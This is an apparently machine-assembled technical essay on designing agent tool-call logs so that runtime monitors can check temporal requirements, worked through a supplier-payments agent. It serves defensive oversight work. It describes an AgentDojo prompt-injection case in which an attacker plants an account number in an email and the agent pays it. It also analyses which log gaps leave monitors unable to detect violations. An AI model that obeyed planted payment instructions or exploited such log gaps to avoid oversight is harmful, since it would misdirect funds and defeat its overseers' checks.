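# Designing action and tool-call logs so that temporal requirements on language-model agents can be checked

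## Runs, logs, requirements and verdicts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The model only produces text, some of which takes the form of tool calls. A tool call names a function that the developers have made available and gives its arguments, for instance `send_payment` with a payee and an amount. The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next step. The model then proposes another call or stops. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write each step as a tuple $c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$, which holds the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the step's position in the sequence.

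Much of the harm an agent can do is not visible in any single call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two executions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Both make the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, and send money. The legitimate execution sends the money to an account number returned by the transaction history, while the attacked one sends it to a number that appears only in an email, where an attacker planted it. The final call alone is not enough to distinguish the two executions.

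The requirements that matter here are often temporal, meaning that they concern the order and timing of events. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, checks executions against such requirements, either during the execution or after it. It does not depend on understanding the model. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats the language model as an opaque component whose reasoning cannot be verified, but whose observable behaviour a monitor can still check. Some of that behaviour may not reach the monitor.

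### What happens and what gets recorded

A run is everything that happens in one execution of an agent, whether or not anything records it. An event is one thing that happens in a run, such as a tool call, a response, an approval or a change of permissions. An entry is the log's record of one event, and the log is the sequence of entries that a monitor or an auditor can read. The log schema specifies which events get an entry and which fields an entry has.

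Writers on the subject often use "trace" for both the run and the log, which causes problems only when the log doesn't match the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent's transcript that contains the same payment instruction twice. The tool may have executed twice, or one execution may have left two records. In another of its cases, the software records that it has dispatched a call, the ticket service creates ticket 8421, and the worker process dies before it can store the result. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may omit the call or show a request without an answer, even though the ticket exists. This is a reason to treat a call and its response as two events, although the AgentLTL tuple combines them.

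Some events involve no tool call. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) defines a trace as a finite sequence of events with increasing times. It notes that a read may lengthen the trace without changing the world, and that an outside change may go unobserved and so be missing from the trace. For example, an administrator might use a separate console to withdraw an agent's permission.

### The temporal operators

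Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to earlier or later moments. A formula is true or false at a particular event in a run, and "earlier" and "later" are relative to that event.

| Operator | True at an event when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{P}\varphi$ (once in the past) | $\varphi$ holds at this event or held at an earlier one | An approval came at some point before this payment |
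| $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ (since) | $\psi$ held at some event up to now, and $\varphi$ has held at every event after it | Nobody has restored the permission since the withdrawal |
| $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later event | The user hears about this failure sooner or later |
| $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later event | From here on, no payment exceeds 10,000 euros |
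| $\mathsf{P}_{[0,24h]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some event at most 24 hours back | An approval came within the last day |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}_{[0,6h]}\,\psi$ | as for since, with $\psi$ at most 6 hours back | The withdrawal is at most six hours old and still in force |
| $\mathsf{F}_{[0,1h]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some event within the next hour | The user hears about this failure within the hour |
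| $\mathsf{G}_{[0,1h]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every event in the next hour | No payment goes out for an hour after this alarm |

The timed operators are ambiguous. $\mathsf{P}_I\varphi$ usually means that some past occurrence of $\varphi$ lies in the window $I$. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use a stricter reading, in which only the most recent occurrence counts. The two readings agree when the window begins at zero, because if any approval is less than a day old, so is the latest. They can disagree when a rule requires a cooling-off period, such as an approval between one and 24 hours old. If there were approvals three hours ago and ten minutes ago, the payment satisfies this rule under the usual reading but not under Bollig's. All the windows below begin at zero.

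Requirements on agents also need to talk about data, because an approval for one payee should not license a payment to another. Quantifiers do this work. Kekatos and colleagues use metric first-order temporal logic, which combines quantifiers over data with timed operators, and their basic pattern is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall a.\,(\mathit{destructive}(a) \to \mathsf{P}\,\mathit{approved}(a)).$$

Whenever a destructive action $a$ happens, an approval of $a$ must have come before it. A monitor checked obligations of this pattern against recorded attack sequences. One sequence consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and a delete, and the monitor reports no violation because the confirmation precedes the delete. Another contains an export with no earlier approval, and the monitor reports a violation.

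### Three verdicts

Standard temporal logic judges infinite sequences of events, while a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, dealt with this mismatch by giving the monitor three possible answers: true, false and inconclusive. Let $u$ be the finite sequence of events so far and let $w$ stand for any infinite continuation. The verdict on a requirement $\varphi$ is

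- satisfied, if $uw$ satisfies $\varphi$ for every $w$;
- violated, if $uw$ fails $\varphi$ for every $w$;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy $\varphi$ and others do not.

Satisfied and violated are the conclusive verdicts, and a monitor that reports either one never has to change it. If every continuation of $u$ satisfies the requirement, so does every continuation of any extension of $u$, and the same holds for violation.

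For some requirements, no finite run can ever give a conclusive verdict. The classical definition of monitorability, which Bollig credits to Pnueli and Zaks and which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart used in their three-valued setting, excludes these requirements. A requirement is monitorable if every finite sequence $u$ can be extended by some finite $v$ so that the verdict on $uv$ is conclusive. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent definition in terms of prefixes. A good prefix guarantees satisfaction, a bad prefix guarantees violation, and an ugly prefix has no extension that is good or bad. A requirement is monitorable exactly when it has no ugly prefix.

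The rule that the agent never pays an account on a block list has the form $\mathsf{G}\,p$. One such payment refutes it, but no finite log confirms it, since the next call may be a forbidden payment. One notification confirms the rule that the agent notifies the user at least once, $\mathsf{F}\,p$, and no finite log refutes it. Both rules are monitorable. But no finite log can confirm or refute the rule that another notification follows every point in the run, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,p$, because either endless notifications or endless silence could follow any such log.

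The definition requires only that a conclusive verdict stay reachable. It doesn't guarantee that one will arrive or specify which verdict is reachable. Chen and colleagues criticize this because developers write code to handle verdicts that can never occur. They propose a finer classification of requirements, based on whether the reachable verdict is only satisfaction, only violation, or either. For example, both verdicts are reachable for the rule that an approval comes at some point and no payment goes out before it. A payment before any approval violates the rule, and an approval before any payment satisfies it.

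A non-monitorable requirement may still yield a verdict on a particular run, because one ugly prefix is enough to make a requirement non-monitorable, and the run may not start with that prefix. In *Towards Partial Monitoring*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) discuss a requirement for which the first event decides whether a verdict is still possible. They argue for monitoring such requirements anyway, with a monitor that can detect when it can no longer reach a verdict and stop.

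Bollig explains that the classical setting assumes an observer who sees every event and a system that might do anything next. In that setting, a verdict is inconclusive only because the future is unknown, but with a real log, unrecorded events can also make it inconclusive.

### When the run has ended

Most agent runs are short. The agent pays the invoices, reports back and stops. Once a run is known to have ended, the monitor no longer has to consider possible continuations and can evaluate the formula on the finite sequence of events. If $p$ is a required notification that has not occurred by the last event, the verdict on $\mathsf{F}\,p$ changes from inconclusive to violated. A prohibition with no breach by then is satisfied. Every formula gets a conclusive verdict if the record is complete and something marks the end of the run.

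Elkoussy and Perez build their system around this difference. Before each tool call executes, their software appends the proposed call to the sequence so far and allows it only if no enforceable rule is definitively violated. Rules that require some later event cannot be refuted yet, so the software checks them only when the trace is complete.

The end of a run can also change what a formula means. On an infinite run, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,p$ requires infinitely many notifications. On a finite run, it holds exactly when the last event is a notification, since every earlier event then has a notification after it. A developer who wrote the formula for a long-lived service probably did not intend this.

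### A payments agent and six requirements

The running example is an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It has five tools: `read_inbox` fetches messages, `lookup_vendor` returns a supplier's details from the company's register, `request_approval` asks an authorized person or system to approve a payment, `send_payment` orders the transfer, and `notify_user` sends the user a message. An administrator can withdraw the agent's permission to pay and restore it later. The agent has this permission at the start of every run.

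In the formulas, $p$ is a payee, $m$ an amount, $n$ an account number, $x$ a particular payment, $v$ a person or system, and $c$ a particular call to `lookup_vendor`. The event $\mathit{request}(v,x)$ is $v$'s original request for payment $x$, not the agent's later call to `request_approval`. Each formula shows only the arguments it uses, and no two events share a position in the run.

| | Requirement | Formula |
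|---|---|---|
| A | Each payment has an earlier approval for the same payee and amount. | $\mathsf{G}\,\forall p,m.\,(\mathit{pay}(p,m) \to \mathsf{P}\,\mathit{approve}(p,m))$ |
| B | That approval is at most 24 hours old. | $\mathsf{G}\,\forall p,m.\,(\mathit{pay}(p,m) \to \mathsf{P}_{[0,24h]}\,\mathit{approve}(p,m))$ |
| C | No payment happens while the payment permission is withdrawn. | $\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{pay} \to \neg(\neg\mathit{restore}\;\mathsf{S}\;\mathit{withdraw}))$ |
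| D | Every failed payment is reported to the user before the run ends. | $\mathsf{G}\,\forall x.\,(\mathit{fail}(x) \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{notify}(x))$ |
| E | The approver is not the person who requested the payment. | $\mathsf{G}\,\forall v,x.\,(\mathit{approve}(v,x) \to \neg\mathsf{P}\,\mathit{request}(v,x))$ |
| F | The payee's account number came from a vendor lookup the agent itself made. | $\mathsf{G}\,\forall p,n.\,(\mathit{pay}(p,n) \to \mathsf{P}\,\exists c.\,(\mathit{answer}(c,n) \wedge \mathsf{P}\,\mathit{lookup}(c,p)))$ |

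Writing the requirements as formulas involves some choices. Requirement A allows one approval to cover two identical payments, so an agent that mistakenly sends the same order twice still complies. A company that wants each approval to count only once needs a stronger rule. Requirement B implies A, but not the reverse. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule like B, for data exports, on logs they wrote for the purpose. The same export passed when the consent was 12 hours old, failed when it was 48 hours old, and passed again when the consent was renewed ten hours before the export.

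In Requirement C, "is withdrawn" becomes "a withdrawal has happened and no restoration has happened since", which also covers a permission that is withdrawn and restored repeatedly. Under Requirement E, a self-approval is a violation even if no payment follows it.

Requirement F needs the most care because "came from" is a causal claim, while the formula checks only that the number in the payment matches one returned by an earlier lookup for that payee. An agent that copied the number from an email would still comply if the lookup had returned the same number, which seems tolerable because the money would go to the right account. The formula also requires the lookup result to answer a call the agent made. Kekatos and colleagues impose the same condition so that a planted message formatted like a tool result does not count.

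Requirement D concerns only whether a notification about the failure occurs, not whether its text is clear or true. Clarity and truth depend on what the text means, and Kekatos and colleagues say this kind of monitoring cannot decide policies that depend on meaning.

Under five of the six requirements (A, B, C, E and F), a condition on the past must hold at every event, so a violation is complete as soon as the offending payment or approval happens. While the run is still open, a monitor can detect a violation of these requirements but cannot confirm that the run satisfies them.

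D is different, and on an endless run it would not even be monitorable, because a later notification could always satisfy it for the failures so far and a new failure could always leave it unsatisfied again. It becomes decidable only because the run ends. A company that cannot wait that long can set a deadline by replacing $\mathsf{F}$ with $\mathsf{F}_{[0,1h]}$. The monitor can then report a violation mid-run, as soon as an hour has passed since a failure without a notification.

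## When a log settles a requirement

The verdicts defined so far take events as input. A real monitor has only the log, and two different runs can leave identical logs. The auditor needs to know which run took place only if one satisfies the requirement and the other violates it.

To make this precise, treat the log schema as a function $\ell$ that maps each run $r$ to the log $\ell(r)$ it leaves. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of runs that the system could produce, given what the auditor assumes about it. The runs consistent with a log $l$ are then

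$$C(l)=\{r\in\mathcal{R} : \ell(r)=l\}.$$

For a finished run, the verdict on a requirement $\varphi$ is *satisfied* if every run in $C(l)$ satisfies $\varphi$, *violated* if every run in $C(l)$ violates it, and *inconclusive* if $C(l)$ contains runs of both kinds. The log settles the requirement in the first two cases. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) defines an ideal monitor by the same rule for any kind of observation. The monitor outputs "yes" if all behaviours consistent with the observation have the property, "no" if none do, and "?" otherwise.

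A schema suffices for $\varphi$ on finished runs when no two runs with the same log differ on $\varphi$:

$$\ell(r)=\ell(r')\;\Rightarrow\;(r\models\varphi \Leftrightarrow r'\models\varphi)\qquad\text{for all } r,r'\in\mathcal{R}.$$

This condition holds exactly when some monitor could be right about every finished run. If two runs with the same log differ on $\varphi$, any monitor must give both the same answer, so it either is wrong about one of them or answers "inconclusive". If all runs with the same log agree on $\varphi$, the monitor can in principle take any run that fits the log and evaluate $\varphi$ on it. Treating the schema as a function assumes that the same run always leaves the same log, which is no longer true if entries can get lost.

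### Two runs with one log

Under Requirement A, each payment must have an earlier approval for the same payee and amount. Suppose the company has two suppliers, Acme and Brandt, and the log records every approval and payment but omits the payee.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | approve(Acme, 500), pay(Acme, 500) | approve(Acme, 500), pay(Brandt, 500) |
| Log without payees | approve(500), pay(500) | approve(500), pay(500) |
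| Requirement A | satisfied | violated |

The two runs produce identical logs, but only one satisfies Requirement A, so no monitor can check the requirement from logs with this schema. Recording the payee only in approval entries would not help, because both runs would then produce the log approve(Acme, 500), pay(500).

An insufficient schema can still settle a requirement for some runs. For example, if a log without payees shows a payment of 700 and no earlier approval of 700, the run violates Requirement A whoever received the money. A finished run with no payments satisfies the requirement. But this log can never confirm that a run with a payment satisfies it, because any earlier approvals could have been for somebody else.

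The auditor can check Requirement A without knowing the payees' names. Suppose the software replaces each payee's name with a code that is unique to that payee and never changes. The log might then read approve(k7, 500), pay(k7, 500). Every run consistent with this log satisfies Requirement A, because the requirement depends on whether the two payees are the same, and the codes preserve that.

Methods that take less computation than comparing all consistent runs can miss verdicts of this kind. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, represent an incomplete log by labelling each atomic statement true, false or unknown, and evaluate the formula from those labels. With the coded log, "the agent paid Acme 500" and "someone approved 500 for Acme" are both unknown, so the implication between them is unknown too, and the same goes for Brandt.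 The labels don't record that the two statements are either both true or both false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) instead uses an equivalence relation on atomic propositions to describe what a monitor cannot distinguish. If that relation treats all payees as equivalent, it loses the same information. Neither approach would give a wrong verdict here, and a designer can avoid the problem by writing the requirement in terms of codes instead of names.

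The 2024 paper also warns against treating the absence of a proposition as its negation, which is an easy mistake to make with agent logs. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail tasks and must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. None of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool, but in 52.5% of the runs the user gives explicit permission in a message before the agent makes a change. A monitor that read only the tool calls, and assumed the user had not approved whenever there was no approval entry, would report a violation in all of those runs.

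### The open future and the unrecorded past

While a run is still in progress, a complete run is consistent with the log if some initial part of it produces the log recorded so far. Consistent runs can differ in what happens next, what has already happened, or both.

If a complete log ends just after payment 17 fails, before the agent has notified the user, requirement D is inconclusive only because the agent may still send the notification. Waiting until the run ends resolves this.

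If the log of a finished run reads approve(500), pay(500), with no payees, some runs consistent with the log satisfy Requirement A and others violate it. The run is over, so no later entries can settle the question.

Both causes can be present at once. Suppose payments 17 and 18 have failed and the agent has since sent two notifications, but the log omits which payment each notification is about. The run is still going, so another payment may fail later. If the notifications covered both failures, the agent has done everything Requirement D demands so far. If both were about payment 17, it must still send one about payment 18. The end of the run removes the uncertainty about later events, but the verdict stays inconclusive because the log doesn't show which case occurred. More notifications would not have changed this, since all of them might concern payment 17.

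Later events sometimes resolve a gap in the earlier log, but they aren't guaranteed to occur. The agent might fetch a bank statement that names the payee, which fills the gap if the log keeps what the tool returned. A later event might also make the gap irrelevant. For example, a payment of 700 without any approval of that amount violates Requirement A regardless of who received the earlier 500.

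Garg and colleagues further distinguish two kinds of gap in a log's record of the past. A log may lack facts that are stored elsewhere, as when a hospital records its transmissions in one place and its doctors' roles in another, and merging the two logs supplies them. A log may also omit that certain past moments existed, which makes it impossible to check a condition that must hold at every past moment. They also describe a kind of incompleteness that doesn't depend on time. Some conditions, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious, need human judgement, and no ordinary system log contains the answer.

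Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, separate the past from the future in their logic. They describe a situation as a pair $(s,\sigma)$, where $s$ is what the system has sent to the monitor so far and $\sigma$ is everything it will send later. One operator requires a formula to hold for every possible $\sigma$. Other operators require it to hold under every change the channel could make to $s$ by losing, repeating, reordering or corrupting messages. The paper proves that the order of the two kinds of operator doesn't affect the result, because each acts on only one part of the pair. The proof relies on any future being possible after any past. If an assumption links the two, for example that no payments follow a shutdown, the order can matter.

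A requirement that is monitorable with full information can also become unmonitorable because of a gap in the schema. Suppose an administrator withdraws and restores the payment permission through a console that writes nothing to the log. With full information, a payment during a withdrawal would refute Requirement C immediately. Without a record of withdrawals, no log of an unfinished run can refute or confirm the requirement, because any given payment may or may not have happened during a withdrawal. The log can give a conclusive verdict only for runs that end without a payment, and that verdict is "satisfied".

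Ciccone and colleagues show the same effect with a system whose possible executions form a tree. The requirement is that no path from the root begins with the event $a$. A monitor that follows a single path and has observed $b$ twice can never reach a verdict, because another path may begin with $a$. The requirement becomes monitorable if the monitor can observe any finite set of paths. A log that covers only one of several cooperating agents has a similar limitation.

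### Recording more never undoes a verdict

Adding true information to a log cannot overturn a conclusive verdict. Suppose the schema $\ell'$ records at least as much as $\ell$, in the sense that deleting entries or fields from $\ell'(r)$ always gives $\ell(r)$. Two runs with the same log under $\ell'$ then also have the same log under $\ell$. So the runs consistent with the richer log form a subset of those consistent with the poorer one:

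$$C'(\ell'(r))\subseteq C(\ell(r)).$$

If every run in the larger set satisfies $\varphi$, so does every run in the subset, and the same holds for violation. The subset is not empty, because it contains the run that took place. The richer log therefore gives the same conclusive verdict.

The last step depends on the entries being true. A false entry can exclude the actual run from the subset, and the monitor then bases its verdict on runs that did not happen.

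Ciccone and colleagues prove a version of this result for observations in general. Garg and colleagues prove one for their three labels, where a statement labeled unknown may become true or false as the log grows, but one labeled true or false never changes. So a schema that suffices for a requirement still suffices after a designer adds fields. The added fields may not help, though. If the log omits payees, recording the time of every event to the microsecond does not distinguish Run 1 from Run 2 when their events happen at the same times.

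### Assumptions in place of fields

The set of consistent runs depends on both $\mathcal{R}$ and the log. An assumption about the system removes runs from $\mathcal{R}$, which can have the same effect as recording another field.

Suppose the payment server rejects every call that lacks an earlier approval for the same payee and amount, and the log lists only the payments that the server accepted. Every run in $\mathcal{R}$ then satisfies Requirement A, so the log does not have to record payees or approvals, but the auditor is relying entirely on the server to enforce the rule.

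A weaker assumption about the server can make up for a missing log field only in some runs. Suppose the server checks that the payee has some earlier approval but ignores the amount, and the log again omits payees. If the log is approve(500), pay(500), the only approval must have been for the payee, so the run satisfies Requirement A. If the log is approve(500), approve(300), pay(500), the approval of 300 may have been for Brandt, and the agent may have paid Brandt 500. The server would have accepted that payment, so the verdict is inconclusive.

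*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) shows how an assumption can settle a requirement about an event that the monitor cannot observe. The requirement is that an event $a$ occurs within the first ten units of time and that an event $b$ does not occur within the first twenty. The monitor cannot observe $b$, so without an assumption it can never confirm the requirement. The example assumes that $b$ never occurs in the first unit of time, nor within ten units after any $a$. The monitor observes $a$ at time 0, between times 6 and 7, and between times 15 and 16. The first $a$ rules out $b$ until time 10, the second until at least time 16, and the third until at least time 25. At time 16 the monitor can therefore report that the requirement is satisfied, four units before the twenty-unit period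 ends.

The same reasoning could apply to Requirement C when the administrator's console writes nothing to the log. Suppose a server issues payment tokens only while the permission is in force, each token lasts ten minutes, and the administrator cannot withdraw the permission until the current token expires. A log that records the tokens and the time of each payment can then show that the agent had permission when it made a payment, even though the log doesn't record withdrawals.

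An agent's setup can also supply the assumption. Kekatos and colleagues found no approvals in 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo. Each run has exactly one user message, which states the task before the agent starts, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools resembles an approval. They define an approval as a response to a proposed action, so the user has no chance to give one. An auditor who knows this can conclude that no approvals took place, even if the log has no field for them. A rule like Requirement A then gets a conclusive verdict on every run. A run violates the rule if the agent paid anyone and satisfies it otherwise.

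Kekatos and colleagues nevertheless call policies tied to a specific approval "unevaluable" on this data, after finding no approval calls in 1,545 banking runs. In practice they are right. Without approval calls, a verdict can be conclusive but shows only whether the agent made a payment, which doesn't distinguish attacks from legitimate tasks that also involve payments. The conclusion that no payment was approved also depends on counting only approval calls as approval. A user who opens the run by telling the agent to pay Acme 500 euros has arguably already approved that payment, and a monitor that counted this as approval would have to read the user's message.

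### When the log contradicts the assumption

The server is supposed to reject every unapproved payment, but a log that does record payees and approvals could show that it accepted a payment to Brandt with no earlier approval for Brandt. No run in which the server rejects every unapproved payment could have produced this log, so $C(l)$ is empty. It is then vacuously true both that every run in $C(l)$ satisfies Requirement A and that every run in $C(l)$ violates it, so the rule for verdicts gives contradictory results.

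Cimatti and colleagues therefore use a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", written $\times$, for logs that no run permitted by the assumption could have produced. Their monitor reports satisfied or violated only if at least one permitted run fits the log. They prove that further observation can change a satisfied or violated verdict only to $\times$, and that $\times$ is permanent. Tightening the assumption or making the observations more precise can also change a satisfied or violated verdict only to $\times$, though it can change an inconclusive verdict to any other.

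An agent can meet the requirement and still get an out-of-model verdict. In the example with $a$ and $b$, suppose the monitor can observe both events, and $a$ occurs at times 5 and 18 and $b$ at time 25. The requirement holds, because $a$ occurred within the first ten units and $b$ did not occur in the first twenty. But the verdict is out-of-model, because $b$ followed an $a$ after only seven units, which the assumption excludes.

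A monitor should therefore report $\times$ together with the verdict it would reach without the assumption. For the payment to Brandt, that second verdict is "violated". The operator then learns that the agent made an unapproved payment and that the server's check failed. The failed check casts doubt on every earlier verdict that relied on it.

The monitor can only do this if the log contains the evidence. If the log omits payees, it might show only approve(500), pay(500) after the unapproved payment to Brandt, which is compatible with a working server. The monitor would then wrongly report Requirement A as satisfied. So a designer who drops a field because an assumption makes it redundant may also remove the evidence that could show the assumption is false. This is a reason to keep some redundant fields, at least for checks that nobody verifies in another way.

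### When a missing field makes a policy undecidable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) makes a stronger claim about missing fields. It concerns structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. Evaluating a policy $\pi$ on an audit record $L$ gives one of three results: comply, violate, or $\bot$, which means that the record is not enough to decide. Each policy has a set $F_\pi$ of required fields and a set $S_\pi$ of steps whose recorded fields could help to decide it. For a policy about approvals, $S_\pi$ includes the approval steps. The set $\hat F(s;L)$ contains all the fields that the record's entries preserve about step $s$.

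Their Proposition 1 states that if $S_\pi$ is not empty and some required field $f\in F_\pi$ is missing from $\hat F(s;L)$ for every step $s\in S_\pi$, then $\pi(L)=\bot$.

The proof is short. Deciding $\pi$ requires the preserved fields of the relevant steps, taken together, to include every required field:

$$F_\pi\subseteq\bigcup_{s\in S_\pi}\hat F(s;L).$$

If $f$ is missing from all these steps, it is missing from their union, so the inclusion fails and the record does not decide $\pi$.

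Nian and colleagues describe the result as consequential but not deep. They are right that a log can contain millions of events and still be useless for a whole class of policies because its schema lacks one field. But the proof assumes its main step, that a policy cannot be decided without every required field. If "required" means only that the policy mentions the field, and "undecidable" means that some runs consistent with the log satisfy the policy while others violate it, then the proposition fails in several ordinary cases.

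Suppose the log omits payees, and in a finished run someone approves a payment that the agent never makes. Requirement A mentions payees, and the approval is a relevant step, so Proposition 1 gives $\bot$. But every run consistent with the log satisfies Requirement A, because none of them contains a payment. If instead the only approval was for 500 and the agent paid 700, the amounts show that the run violates the requirement, whoever the payees were.

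A missing field may also be inferred from another field. Suppose the log omits payees' names but gives an account number for each approval and each payment, and each supplier has exactly one account, which no other supplier shares. An approval and a payment then have the same payee exactly when their account numbers match, so the log settles Requirement A. Nian and colleagues partly allow for this when they discuss reconstructing records after the fact, saying that analysis cannot recover a field that was omitted everywhere and "left no trace in the surviving content". The proposition does not include this condition. It also makes no allowance for assumptions, such as a server check that would make the payee field redundant.

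A log can also contain every required field somewhere and still not settle the requirement. If approvals include the payee and payments don't, the union in the proof contains the payee field and the inclusion holds, but Run 1 and Run 2 leave the same log. Proposition 1 does not state that the inclusion is sufficient, but a tool that tested decidability only by checking that each field appears somewhere would pass a log that cannot settle Requirement A.

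A definition that avoids these problems has to compare runs. A field $f$ is required for $\varphi$, relative to a sufficient schema and an assumption, if deleting $f$ from the schema would leave two runs in $\mathcal{R}$ with the same log but different verdicts on $\varphi$. Without $f$, the monitor therefore cannot settle some finished runs, but it may still settle others. For example, the payee is required for Requirement A when nothing else identifies it, but a run without payments still gets a verdict if the payee field is deleted.

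Proposition 1 concludes that a particular record $L$ is undecided, so its condition must concern $L$ itself. At least one run consistent with $L$ must comply with the policy, and at least one must violate it. With this condition the proposition is true, but it is little more than the definition of an inconclusive verdict.

By this definition, whether a field is required depends on what else the log contains. If approvals and payments include both the supplier's name and its account number, and each determines the other, then neither field is required on its own, but dropping both would make Requirement A undecidable in some runs. A requirement therefore may not have a single list of required fields, which makes the smallest log harder to find.

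### The share of policies a record decides

Nian and colleagues turn decidability into a measure, the structural policy decidability rate. For a set $\Pi$ of policies and a record $L$, it is

$$\mathrm{SPDR}(\Pi,L)=\frac{|\{\pi\in\Pi:\pi(L)\neq\bot\}|}{|\Pi|},$$

and it equals 1 if there are no policies.

In one finished run, the agent looks up Acme, obtains an approval for 500 and pays Acme 500 at the account number from the lookup. The log omits payees and records everything else. Requirements A and B are inconclusive because the approval may have been for Brandt. Requirement F is inconclusive because the lookup may have been for Brandt too. Requirements C, D and E don't depend on the payee, and the log settles all three. Judged by the runs consistent with the log, the rate is 3/6, or 0.5. If the agent had only read its inbox and stopped, the same schema would have settled all six requirements,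 a rate of 1.

The rate therefore depends on the runs as well as the schema. An agent that rarely makes payments will score well even with a poor log. Anyone comparing schemas by this rate should apply them to the same runs, which should include payments, failures and permission changes. Nian and colleagues count an execution as auditable only if seven measures, including this rate, each meet a threshold, but they give no guidance on where to set it.

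The rate also counts a policy as unsettled when the record is enough to settle almost all of it. Garg and colleagues studied the 84 clauses of the US health privacy rule, HIPAA, that govern the transmission of patient information. They estimated that their method could automatically settle every atomic condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, leaving the rest to a person. Counting only the clauses that need no human input gives a rate of about 20%, which ignores the conditions a program could settle in the other 24.

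## Recording tool names and arguments

A log that lists only the names of the tools the agent called, in order, is enough for many checks. Elkoussy and Perez define several of AgentLTL's built-in predicates on names alone. These predicates test whether the agent called a tool, how often it called it, and whether its first call to one tool came before its first call to another. A monitor could use the names to check that the payments agent looked up a vendor before its first payment, or that it made at most ten payments in a run.

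Tool names alone don't show which payment an approval covers. If a log omits payees and amounts, a reader can tell whether a finished run meets Requirement A only if the run contains no payments or makes a payment before any approval has been given. Every other finished run is inconclusive, because the approvals and payments might all be for the same 500 euros to Acme, or one payment might have gone to a payee nobody approved. Counting approvals and payments doesn't help, because one approval can cover several identical payments.

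How many failures a log misses by leaving out arguments depends on how agents fail. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, checking names and arguments separately. Depending on the model, agents passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of tools, but between 74% and 100% of the checks on arguments copied from the prompt. A log of tool names alone would have exposed most of those failures. This may not hold in other settings, because the tools in this benchmark do integer arithmetic and no attacker is trying to mislead the agent.

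Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, found a case where the arguments mattered much more. In the patient-intake tasks of SOP-Bench, a benchmark of industrial procedures, the agent looks up facts such as whether the patient's insurance is valid, then registers the patient with the results. The registration tool ignores its inputs and returns the stored correct answer, and the scorer doesn't read arguments. The researchers ran each of the 35 tasks five times with small open models. Among the runs the benchmark counted as successes, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's included a registration call with inputs that didn't match the lookup results.

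### Variables that link entries

Requirement A ties approvals to payments through its quantified variables:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall p,m.\,(\mathit{pay}(p,m) \to \mathsf{P}\,\mathit{approve}(p,m)).$$

The payee $p$ and the amount $m$ occur in both events. A monitor can evaluate the formula by keeping a table of approved pairs. When it reads an approval of 500 for Acme, it adds (Acme, 500) to the table, and when it reads a payment, it looks for the same pair there. Log entries for approvals and payments must therefore both record the payee and the amount, and the monitor must be able to tell whether two values are equal.

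The log must also record each approved payee together with the approved amount. Suppose someone approves 500 for Acme and 300 for Brandt, and the agent then pays Brandt 500. Brandt and 500 each appear in an earlier approval, but not in the same one. A log that listed approved payees and amounts separately would not reveal the violation.

The variables in the other requirements identify their linking fields in the same way. In Requirement F, the payee $p$ links the payment to the lookup, the account number $n$ links the payment to the answer, and the call identifier $c$ links the answer to the lookup. The log can omit any argument that appears in no formula, such as the reference text on a bank transfer.

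Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write such links as explicit equations. One rule requires that before the agent reads file $f_1$, it must have opened some file $f_2$ with $f_1 = f_2$. In another example, the linking value is not an argument of either call. Before a customer-service agent fetches the details of an order, it must have looked up a user by email. The rule allows any email, but the user ID returned by the lookup must match the order's owner, who is named in the shop's database and not in the agent's request. Tool names and arguments alone are not enough to check this rule, so their system queries the database just before the call and stores the answer with the event.

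If a log omits a field that links related calls, a tool that treats the log as complete can wrongly allow some actions and wrongly forbid others. Anand and colleagues use a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights on routes under 500 km. If the log omitted the route, a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would allow a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and one short route would rule out flights on every other route.

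AgentLTL has a less obvious version of this problem. Its quantifiers range over values it extracts from the log. If the log has no payee field, AgentLTL extracts no payees, and a rule about every payee holds because there are none to check. The tool would then report that a run with an unapproved payment complies, when the correct verdict is inconclusive. Anyone who applies such a tool to stored logs should first check that the logs contain the fields the quantifiers use.

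### Shells, browsers and code interpreters

When a tool can do many different things, its name reveals little about what the agent did. An agent can use `run_shell` to list a directory or to erase a disk, so the log must also include the command.

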